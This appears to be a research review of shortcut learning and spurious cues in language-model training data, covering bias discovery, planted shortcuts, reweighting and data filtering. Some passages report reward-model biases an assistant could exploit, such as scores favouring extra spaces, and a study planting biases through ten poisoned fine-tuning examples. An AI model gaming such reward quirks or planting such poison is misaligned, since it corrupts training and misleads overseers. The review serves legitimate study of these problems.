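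Retraining only each model's last layer, on data balanced with the patterns, raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using groups that people had labelled by hand. With a product of experts, however, BERT did worse using the patterns (66.0%) than using the PMI words (69.3%).

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the proposal and statistical stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score answers during an assistant's training. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" marked preferred answers, with an odds ratio of 22.7. In the Focus part, answers over 300 words were more often rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the safety part, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161, but refusing may be the right answer.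 None of the 95 candidates passed in the part on following precise instructions. The run did not include a reward model, so it does not show whether reward models use these regularities in the benchmark.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested a reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. One language model proposed attributes of answers, others rewrote answers to add or remove them, and a judge model compared the results. An attribute counted as a bias if the reward model gave higher scores to answers with it but the judge model did not prefer them. Of 17 candidates, 10 held up on new prompts. The proposing model was not told that it was looking for biases, to help keep it from repeating ones from its training data.

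Their most surprising finding was that the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search found this by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling errors as an attribute. The reward model penalised spelling errors, but later variations on the idea led to extra spaces. This is better evidence than the MNLI results that language models can help find biases nobody suspected. In a test with planted biases, the language model did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share did not, so it would probably miss many rare cues.

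### Edits that change more than one thing

Any conclusion drawn from an edit depends on what else the edit changed. Some methods assume it changed nothing else. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), for example, defines its editor as a model that sets the shortcut to a chosen value and leaves the remaining content unchanged, then uses a prompted language model as the editor.

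A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that *UNMASK* accepted. The correct label still applied in 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But if a classifier rightly lowered its probability of contradiction by 50 points on one pair in ten, the average would fall by 5 points even with no shortcut, and the drops for the contradiction patterns were only 7 to 10 points.

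*RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models, checks its edits by reversing them. If the edits changed only the intended attribute, reversing them should restore the original scores. The scores were not restored, so at least one of the two edits had changed something else. *RATE* therefore compares texts edited once with texts edited twice, so that both versions contain side effects of editing. Wang and colleagues instead used rewriters from three companies, because an effect common to all three is less likely to be a side effect of one rewriter. *UNMASK* took neither precaution, and either would make its smaller effects more convincing.

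### Searching with sparse autoencoders

A language model that proposes cues can only suggest what it notices in the examples it reads. A sparse autoencoder starts from a large, fixed list of concepts instead. It is a small network that converts a language model's internal state for a token, x, into a much longer list of numbers,

a = σ(Wx + b)

where W and b are learned and σ is a function applied to each number. Training rewards the network for reconstructing x from a while keeping most of a at zero. Each position in the list then tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

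Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a list of 65,536 positions, about 61,500 of which had descriptions written by a language model. They looked for concepts that often appear in the same text although their descriptions are unrelated. In one test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method found the combinations, but a language model given the same texts found them only in some shuffled orders. In a related task, using language models alone to describe how datasets differ cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder method.

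They also searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter model. Mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with the word "hope" in the responses, which came from the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model given the data had not identified this correlation. On new prompts, Tülu 3 was most likely to use the phrase for problems that had several parts and featured a character, including some about coding. It had therefore learned a correlation that nobody had listed in advance, although the phrase itself came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data.

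In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that predict a given outcome, such as a review's rating. This is closer to looking for label cues. They used regression to select predictive autoencoder features and had a language model describe only those. On three real datasets, 45 of their 60 descriptions were significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for the other methods they tested. Their method was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that use language models throughout. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

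Faint cues remain difficult because the description has to be very accurate. Movva and colleagues proved that

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ δ

where S is how much the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs between texts with and without the feature. For uncommon features, δ is roughly one minus the precision or recall of the description, whichever is lower. If a feature shifts the outcome by 40 points and its description is 90% accurate by both measures, the described concept must shift it by about 30 points or more. If the feature shifts it by only 5 points, the same accuracy guarantees nothing, so a weak cue that the autoencoder detects can still disappear when a language model puts it into words.

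## Experiments with planted shortcuts of graded subtlety

A cue that is hard to describe is also hard to find in real data, but an experimenter can plant one and test whether models learn it. The experimenter chooses the cue's form and strength in advance, and so doesn't have to guess what the model might be using. Sanh and colleagues put digits in front of MNLI hypotheses, which is about as plain as a planted cue can be. Others have planted subtler cues, such as a writing style or a sentence structure.

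Most experimenters plant a shortcut by inserting text, but filtering the data can also create one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered real restaurant reviews, keeping only the positive ones that mentioned the ambiance and the negative ones that didn't. A model trained on them learned to predict that a review was positive whenever it mentioned the ambiance.

The basic measure of reliance is

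gap = accuracy when the cue agrees with the label − accuracy when it disagrees

A model that ignores the cue has a gap near zero. With two labels, a model that always follows the cue has a gap of 100 points.

### From a single word to a writer's style

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) plants seven types of cue, which it groups into occurrence, style and concept. The examples below are based on a favourable beer review, "Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel."

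| Group | Cue | Example text | What the cue contrasts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | "Great balance. Honestly, awesome mouthfeel." | No such word |
| Occurrence | Synonym | "Honestly, great balance. Frankly speaking, awesome mouthfeel." | No such phrase |
| Occurrence | Category | "I wrote this review in the US. Great balance." | A city instead of a country |
| Style | Register | "The beer exhibits remarkable equilibrium on the palate" | Casual language |
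| Style | Author | "Hark! A brew of wondrous balance and excellent mouthfeel" | Hemingway instead of Shakespeare |
| Concept | Occurrence | "The aroma smells like slight bitter malt. Great balance." | A remark about appearance |
| Concept | Correlation | "Incredible smell", followed by praise for the mouthfeel | A bad smell with a bad mouthfeel |

The occurrence and style cues went into Yelp reviews, rated from 1 to 5, and short texts covering four emotions from the Go Emotions dataset. The concept cues went into beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for palate. For the category cue, the test used countries and cities absent from the training data, so memorising names would not help. The large language model Llama 2 70B rewrote the texts in the different styles.

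On Yelp, "honestly" appeared in none of the 1-star reviews, 25% of the 2-star ones, and so on up to all of the 5-star ones. The "anti-test" set reversed these rates. A model that used only this cue, predicting 5 stars when "honestly" was present and 1 star when it was absent, would score 40% on the normal test and 0% on the anti-test. In some runs, Zhou and colleagues weakened the cue by multiplying its rates in the training data by 0.8 or 0.6, but left the rates in the tests unchanged.

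They fine-tuned BERT-base (110 million parameters), Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The table shows how many points of macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for all labels, each model lost between the normal test and the anti-test. Each cell gives the loss after training at full strength, then at 0.6.

| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
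|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, single term | 48 / 5 | 32 / 7 | 11 / 4 | 23 / 6 |
| Emotions, synonym | 34 / 4 | 8 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 19 / 4 |
| Emotions, category | 43 / 7 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Emotions, register | 49 / 12 | 36 / 13 | 37 / 17 | 32 / 14 |
| Emotions, author | 45 / 16 | 31 / 8 | 34 / 15 | 37 / 14 |
| Beer, concept occurrence | 13 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / −5 |
| Beer, concept correlation | 21 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 23 / 0 |

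With the training cue at full strength, the Llama models lost less than BERT in almost every case. On Go Emotions, though, they lost almost nothing to the category cue but 31 to 37 points to the style cues. With the weaker training cue, all three Llama models lost slightly more to the register cue than BERT did.

The two Llama 2 models give the cleanest comparison of model size. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the loss from "honestly" fell from 32 to 11 points, while the losses from register and author rose slightly. The substitution claim predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin because the 13B model's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for "honestly" and 16 for the author cue.

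The rewriting may also have exaggerated how readily models rely on style cues. After training with the author cue, Llama 3 correctly classified 84% of the original Go Emotions texts but only 75% of the rewritten ones, even though the cue could help with the rewritten ones. Shakespearean English evidently obscures some of the emotion, which makes the style relatively more useful for predicting the label.

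BERT and the Llamas differ in tuning method as well as size. Zhou and colleagues tuned the Llamas with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The tuning method can greatly affect whether a model learns a bias. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted biases in 12 instruction-tuned models using ten bad training examples each. The biases took hold in 43.1% of cases with LoRA, the technique behind QLoRA, but in only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Model size had no significant effect.

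On Yelp, BERT's accuracy fell by 19 to 27 points with the shortcuts at full strength, and the Llamas' mostly fell by 1 to 11. The paper's macro F1 scores for the Llamas are unreliable on this dataset. On the normal test for "honestly", the 7B model has an accuracy of 72% and a macro F1 of 51, which is impossible with five equally common labels. Malformed answers may have been counted as extra labels. Zhou and colleagues use these scores to argue that the 13B model is less robust to style than the 7B model. Accuracy also supports this for the author cue, where the 13B model lost 10.6 points and the 7B model lost 5.6.

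The worst result on Yelp is a 56-point loss for the 13B model when the planted shortcut is the word "honestly". This result comes from a single run, in which the model also scored 18% on unmodified reviews, below the 20% expected from guessing. The run looks more like a technical failure than shortcut learning.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. They suggest that Llama 3's better pretraining may help it detect subtle features, which would make it more vulnerable to them. In the beer reviews, Llama 3 lost 23 points when a good smell always went with a good palate, while Llama 2 7B lost 3. They also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none worked against every cue. One of these, A2R, picks out the sentences that matter for the label. It almost eliminated the effect of the category cue, which has its own sentence. On Yelp, it did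 worse than BERT against the style cue, which runs through the whole text.

### Shortcuts in prompts

A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without any training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples and added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every example with one of the labels. They then added the trigger to test texts with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were GPT-2 and OPT, a family of open models from 2022.

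Their abstract reports that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. Averages of their published figures for OPT support this only in part:

| OPT size | Average drop, classification (points) | Average drop, information extraction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| 2.7B | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| 6.7B | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| 13B | 25.9 | 5.5 |

In classification, the drop hardly changed with model size until the largest model. In extraction, where the models had to copy out a film's director or a departure date, the drop was smaller for the largest model than for the smallest in all four tests. GPT-2's drop appears to rise much more steeply with size, but its base version scored about 50% on two-label tasks even without a trigger. That is chance level, so its drop could be small even if the model wasn't robust.

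It is also debatable whether following the trigger is a mistake. The trigger and the meaning of the text predict the labels in the four examples equally well, and a model that learns better from examples will notice both. Words such as "positive" and "negative" make the intended task clear to a person, but a model of that period may not have used them much.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists four failures that grew worse with model size in a 2023 collection of tasks, including overfitting to misleading examples in the prompt. In its tests of three newer models on those tasks (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini), accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as the models reasoned for longer. The 2023 trend may therefore not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

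### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

A sentence's grammatical pattern is harder to notice than an added word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to associate such a pattern with a subject domain. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, every sentence about countries linked one thing to another with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Sentences about genre used a different pattern with an equally vague meaning.

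They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 such sentences. Each model then had to complete facts written either in the pattern it had seen for that type of fact or in a pattern from another type. The table shows accuracy for the versions already tuned to follow instructions. The last two columns use paraphrases, which keep a pattern's meaning but change its grammar.

| Size | Own pattern | Another type's pattern | Own pattern, paraphrased | Another type's pattern, paraphrased |
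|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

Using the wrong pattern lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. The gap for paraphrases also grew with model size, from 9 points at 1B to 34 at 13B, and from 5 to 26 in the versions without instruction tuning. This may be because the largest model learned a more abstract form of the cue, which survives rewording.

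The model's mistakes tend to follow the borrowed pattern. When Shaib and colleagues put Catalonia into the pattern used for stating what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". That answer is reasonable, because the sentences in this dataset express only that two things are associated, so the pattern is the main clue to which fact is wanted. The experiment shows that models learn what a pattern stands for, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at the expense of meaning.

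Shaib and colleagues tried to separate grammar from meaning by replacing words with their opposites. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more with the fact's own grammatical pattern, as if the meaning made no difference. But one replacement was "lack a superficial detachment", which means roughly the same as the original. When they filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%. The models seem to have relied on wording and grammar together, since grammar alone gave them little help.

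They also looked for the effect in models that others had trained. On tweets labelled for sentiment, they replaced some words in the prompt templates with synonyms, then compared a model's accuracy on templates it had originally answered correctly with its accuracy on those it had not. OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on the first group and 48% on the second, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. This comparison is biased, because a model will usually do better on close variants of prompts it got right than on variants of prompts it got wrong, whatever the reason for the original errors. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they could not confirm that it had trained on these templates.

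### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a model learns or ignores a cue depends on how easily it can extract the cue compared with the intended feature, and on how much evidence against the cue the training data contain.

They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who has the model's representations of the texts. The number is low if a classifier can learn to detect the feature accurately from a few examples. The relative extractability of the intended feature is

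R = MDL(cue) / MDL(intended feature)

so a high R means that the intended feature is comparatively easy to extract. The evidence against the cue is the share of training examples that have the cue without the intended feature.

In one experiment, a small network classified lists of ten numbers, and the cue was whether the list contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether the list contained a 1, R was about 1.3, and the network learned the right rule with 0.1% of the data contradicting the cue. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, R was about 0.001, and the network still failed when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue.

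They then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 combinations of cue and grammatical rule. In one, the rule was that "ever" needs a negation in the right place, and the cue was any negation at all. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" satisfies both. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is an exception, because it contains a negation but is ungrammatical. For each combination, they found the smallest share of such exceptions in the training data that let the model learn the rule almost perfectly. The higher R was, the fewer exceptions the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. For some combinations with a high R, the models learned the rule without any exceptions. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

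Their account fits Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models are more robust mainly because they generalise from a few exceptions. When exceptions were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the account to reinforcement learning.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, used artificial data to separate the two factors, which they call predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the share of cases in which a feature indicates the right label, and they raised availability by making a feature's signal larger. They measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. Networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when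 its signal was 64 times as large as that of an intended feature that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks did so more, while linear models had little such bias. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the effect of depth may not apply to large pretrained models. The two factors may also be hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for shortcuts that were more strongly correlated with the true label.

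### What the theory predicts for larger models

Suppose moving to a larger model with more pretraining multiplies the MDL of the intended feature by a and the MDL of the cue by b. Then R is multiplied by b/a. A plain cue such as the word "honestly" is easy for any model to extract, so b is close to 1. If the intended feature becomes easier to extract, a is below 1, so R rises and the larger model needs fewer exceptions to stop relying on the cue.

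With a subtle cue, b may also be well below 1, and R can rise or fall. The MDL values in the table are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model, style becomes much easier | Larger model, style becomes slightly easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL of the intended feature | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| MDL of "honestly" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MDL of writing style | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| R for "honestly" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
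| R for writing style | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In both cases the larger model becomes less prone to use "honestly", but it becomes more prone to use style in the first case and less prone in the second. The theory therefore supports the claim that reliance on obvious cues falls with size, but it doesn't determine whether reliance on subtle cues rises or falls. That depends on whether the cue or the task gets easier more quickly as size increases.

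*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) proves under certain assumptions that learning to predict missing words protects a model against word-level cues. If the model can estimate from the context how likely a cue word is, that estimate is at least as informative as the word itself and at least as simple to learn from. The argument concerns words, though, and Sun and colleagues' results on authorship suggest that better models also extract style more easily.

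Lovering and colleagues assume that the intended feature always gives the right label and that the model can learn it, so the theory also leaves out the common situation where some examples are too hard for the model. On those examples, a cue remains useful however many exceptions it has.

Planted cues are also much stronger than most natural ones. Even in the Yelp training data with the cue at 0.6 of full strength, a model that looked only for "honestly" would rate 32% of the reviews correctly, compared with 20% by guessing. Yet weakening the cue to that level reduced BERT's accuracy gap from 27 points to under 3. The slight correlations that Gardner and colleagues found between common words and labels are often even weaker, so planting one of them alone would probably produce a gap too small to detect. Real datasets contain thousands of such correlations, which a model could combine, but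 these experiments planted only one cue at a time.

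## Balancing word cues out of the training data

Researchers can also start with real data and remove as many correlations between words and labels as possible, rather than planting a cue. If models learn word biases from these correlations, a model trained on the balanced data should not show those biases. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) tried this and still found strong evidence of bias in most of its models.

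### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano and colleagues kept every training example but changed how much each one counted. They looked for weights that satisfy, for every word j and label y,

(weight of examples with word j and label y) / (weight of all examples with word j) = 1 / (number of labels)

In SNLI, for example, contradictions should carry a third of the total weight of the examples containing "cat". A program searched for the weights that minimized the squared error from this target across all words that appear in at least 100 examples. Training then multiplied each example's loss by its weight.

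They tried this on SNLI, MNLI and two datasets with two labels each, QNLI and QQP. QNLI's labels mark whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP's mark whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The table shows how far label shares were from balance on average before and after reweighting, where 0.05 means five percentage points. The last column covers 200 random bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), which the program was not set to balance.

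| Dataset | Words balanced | Imbalance of words | Imbalance of bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | – |

The method made the imbalance in MNLI worse, so Serrano and colleagues left that dataset out of the later experiments. This failure doesn't show that MNLI is impossible to balance, because equal weights gave less imbalance than the weights the program found. On SNLI, the average imbalance fell by only 30%, though most of the words used to test the models became more balanced, often dramatically.

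### Testing the models for leftover bias

To test a model, Serrano and colleagues used the z-test to find the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. For each word, they split the test examples containing it into a usual-label group, where the example has the word's typical label, and an unusual-label group, where it has a different one. They then pooled each group across all the words, so an example containing several of the words could be in both groups.

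A model that relies on the words should be more accurate on the usual-label group. The p-value is the chance of finding at least this many correct answers in that group if the model's correct answers were spread at random across the two groups. The table shows p-values for RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned three times on each version of the data, and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network, trained once on each version without pretraining.

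| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, original data | RoBERTa-large, reweighted | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

On SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias in RoBERTa-large became weaker but remained very strong. On QNLI, the evidence was weak to begin with and disappeared. The LSTMs and their word vectors were trained only on the reweighted data, so pretraining cannot explain their remaining bias.

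Like z-scores, the p-values measure the strength of the evidence for a gap, not its size. The change on SNLI from roughly 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ therefore doesn't show what share of the bias reweighting removed, and the drop in the QQP network's p-value doesn't show that its bias grew much. The accuracy on each group would have been more informative.

The test also assumes that the two groups are equally hard. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite", which is typical of neutral pairs in SNLI. The premises describe photos, which rarely show what someone's favorite thing is, so a pair that contains the word but has another label may be odd or mislabelled. If such pairs are also common in the test data, even a model that ignored the word would do worse on them.

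These results provide little evidence about the effect of scale, because RoBERTa-large and the LSTM differ in design and pretraining as well as size, and the study didn't compare two sizes of one model. The test also leaves out very common words such as "for" and "to", which are among the best examples of weak cues.

### Why the bias might survive

Serrano and colleagues' main explanation is that the word biases return through bigrams. Balancing words made the average bigram less balanced in all three datasets, so a model could learn from bigrams and apply what it learned to the words in them. They conclude that reducing bias in simple and complex features at the same time is probably not feasible.

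This explanation fits some of the three datasets better than others. In QNLI, bigram imbalance rose by about four percentage points, yet this was the only dataset where evidence of bias in RoBERTa-large disappeared. In QQP, the imbalance rose by less than one point, though it was already high. Serrano and colleagues didn't test whether any model used the bigrams.

Some of the increase may be a side effect of uneven weights. Suppose a rare bigram appears in six SNLI examples, two with each label. If one example receives ten times the weight of each of the others because of the other words in it, its label now has 73% of the weight, and the bigram looks strongly biased because of that single example.

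Another explanation they suggest is a lack of variety. Reweighting can make rare examples count more, but it can't create new ones. "Nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions in SNLI's training data and in only 13 other pairs. To reduce the contradictions to a third of the total weight, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. A large network can memorise 13 examples without learning how "nobody" works in an entailed sentence. For words that strongly favour one label, this explanation seems at least as plausible as the bigram one. It is less convincing for a word with 38% of its examples labelled neutral, because the training data may already contain thousands of varied exceptions.

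The third possibility is that examples with unusual labels are mislabeled more often, as with "favorite". Giving them more weight would then also teach the model more mistakes. An experiment could separate the explanations by balancing bigrams as well as words, adding new counterexamples instead of reweighting old ones, and having people check the labels.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. Their results support this for one reweighting method, which left much of the average imbalance in SNLI.

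### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky had already argued that balancing words could not be enough, using a sentiment dataset with four training examples:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no word predicts the label on its own. A model can get every example right by learning what "not" and "very" do, or by memorising the four pairs. A model that has memorised the pairs will label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and can only guess the label for "good" on its own. The same problem can arise with longer phrases, such as "worst day ever".

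The obvious response is to balance pairs as well, but this can remove the task itself. Their example is the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| Input | Original label | Label of the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original data are balanced for single inputs, but a model can still learn the function from them. After the additions, every input has both labels, so there is nothing left to learn. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels. Filtering out the examples a model can solve has the same limit, because filtering with a capable enough model would leave only examples with no usable pattern.

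Nobody proposes to balance whole sentences, so the second argument mainly shows that balancing has to stop at some point. Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether there is a point at which the data contain no spurious correlations but still enough information to learn from, but they don't answer the question. They also accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. The toy examples show that balancing can't be a complete solution, but not how much partial balancing would help on real text.

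### Editing examples to change the label

Instead of changing the weights, people can edit existing texts and label the results. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this removes a word's lean, using the same model of biased writing as before. Two quantities matter for each word i:

- *Edit sensitivity*, s_i, is the share of edited texts containing the word whose label changed.
- The *edit probability*, e_i, is the share of edited texts containing the word in which the edit introduced it.

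If "lean" means how far the share of positive labels is above one half, their result simplifies to

lean after editing = lean before editing × (1 − e_i) × (1 − 2s_i)

A word has no lean after editing if it had none before, if e_i is 1, or if s_i is one half. For e_i to be 1, editors would have to replace every original occurrence of the word with new ones in other texts, which is impractical. The remaining option is to change the label in about half of the edits. Suppose 60% of the texts with some word are positive and editors never add the word themselves. If no edits change the label, the share stays at 60%. If half of them do, it falls to 50%. If all of them do, it falls to 40%, and the word leans equally far toward the negative label.

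Gardner and colleagues compared this with two sets of edits from an earlier paper by Gardner and others. For the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43. Many words leaned towards "yes" in the original questions, but almost none leaned significantly in the edited ones. For the film reviews in IMDb, every edit reversed the label, so the sensitivity was 1, but the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. Some of the improvement in BoolQ could come from the overall mix of answers, because the test compared each word with 50% even if "yes" was more common overall.

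The proof assumes that words, edits and label changes are independent of one another. Gardner and colleagues say this is unrealistic for edits by people, and offer the result as a guideline. Editors should change the label about half the time, regardless of which words they edit, and someone should check the edited data for new correlations between words and labels.

In counterfactually augmented data, people make the smallest change to each text that gives it a different label. This helps if a model trains on the originals and the edits together. Any word that the editor leaves unchanged then appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict either one. Counterfactual edits used to test models for shortcuts are different, because they are meant to keep the label.

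Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactual editing can also hide useful information. For example, suppose a premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. To turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". The model learns that the verb matters, but the number "two" now appears with both labels, so it looks irrelevant. The model may then fail on a pair in which "two" has become "three". Joshi and He also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that editing only a small part of the useful features can produce larger errors than not editing at all.

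The same effect appeared with RoBERTa. Compared with training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples, training on 700 examples plus edited versions that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. Accuracy on pairs where the editor had replaced a word fell from 75.2% to 67.8%. Using more types of edit with the same number of examples improved accuracy on MNLI.

The edits also strengthened known artifacts. Inserting "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction, and adding the edited data increased the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation. Joshi and He found that accuracy then fell on pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. It dropped from 57.5% to 49.6% on a set with "and false is not true" added to each hypothesis, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Entailments also became more common among pairs with high word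 overlap. It is unclear how this affected the models, because those trained with and without the edited data both scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where high overlap doesn't mean entailment.

Better pretraining did not make counterfactual data more useful than ordinary data. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with counterfactual data and 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data, which is no real difference. RoBERTa did worse with counterfactual data, scoring 70.0% compared with 73.8%. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had also found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data, and some loss of robustness on challenge examples. These results concern the edits that crowdworkers tend to make, and a more varied set might do better.

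### Keeping the examples a model is unsure about

Filtering a dataset requires no newly written examples. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that RoBERTa-large gave to each training example's annotated label after every pass through the data. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. Most examples were easy, with high confidence and low variability. A smaller group had low values for both, and many of these were mislabelled. A third group, the ambiguous examples, had high variability.

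They then trained new models on only the most ambiguous third of each dataset. The diagnostic test in the table is a separate inference test covering a range of linguistic skills.

| Training data | SNLI test | Diagnostic test after SNLI | MNLI, matched | Diagnostic test after MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
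| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

Training on a third of the data matched the full dataset's results on ordinary tests and beat them by about two points on other tests. Stricter filtering can make training fail. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, models trained on the most ambiguous 17% or less did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples made training work again.

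Gardner and colleagues ran their z-test on the ambiguous SNLI examples after balancing the labels. Far fewer words exceeded the threshold than in a random sample of the same size. This held for common words weakly associated with a label as well as for extreme cases like "nobody". The filter worked without a list of suspect words, so the result is encouraging for unknown biases. One likely reason is that several weak cues for the same label make an example easy, and the filter removes easy examples. But a filter can also remove nearly every example containing a word like "nobody", which leaves a model little chance to learn its meaning. Neither study tested whether models trained on the filtered data relied less on the balanced words.

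Work on images suggests that such filters handle strong and weak cues differently. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that when a strong cue is easy to learn, scores based on an example's loss mostly reflect whether the cue matches the label. In a set of bird photos, a common bird can look like a difficult example just because of its background. A filter that keeps high-loss examples would then keep exceptions to the cue without measuring how hard the birds are to recognise.

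Weak cues may not affect ease-of-learning scores enough to be noticed. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a classifier to tell men from women in photos, with glasses on 10% of the men and none of the women. The model learned to associate glasses with men, but how easily it learned each photo did not reveal which ones contained glasses. In a different dataset, they added a line to 100 images of one class. The network relied heavily on the line when those images were the hardest to classify without it, and hardly at all when they were the easiest. Their remedy is to remove a small set of hard examples, nearly the opposite of removing easy ones. If text behaves the same way, a filter that keeps hard examples could preserve the ones that teach a model to use a weak cue.

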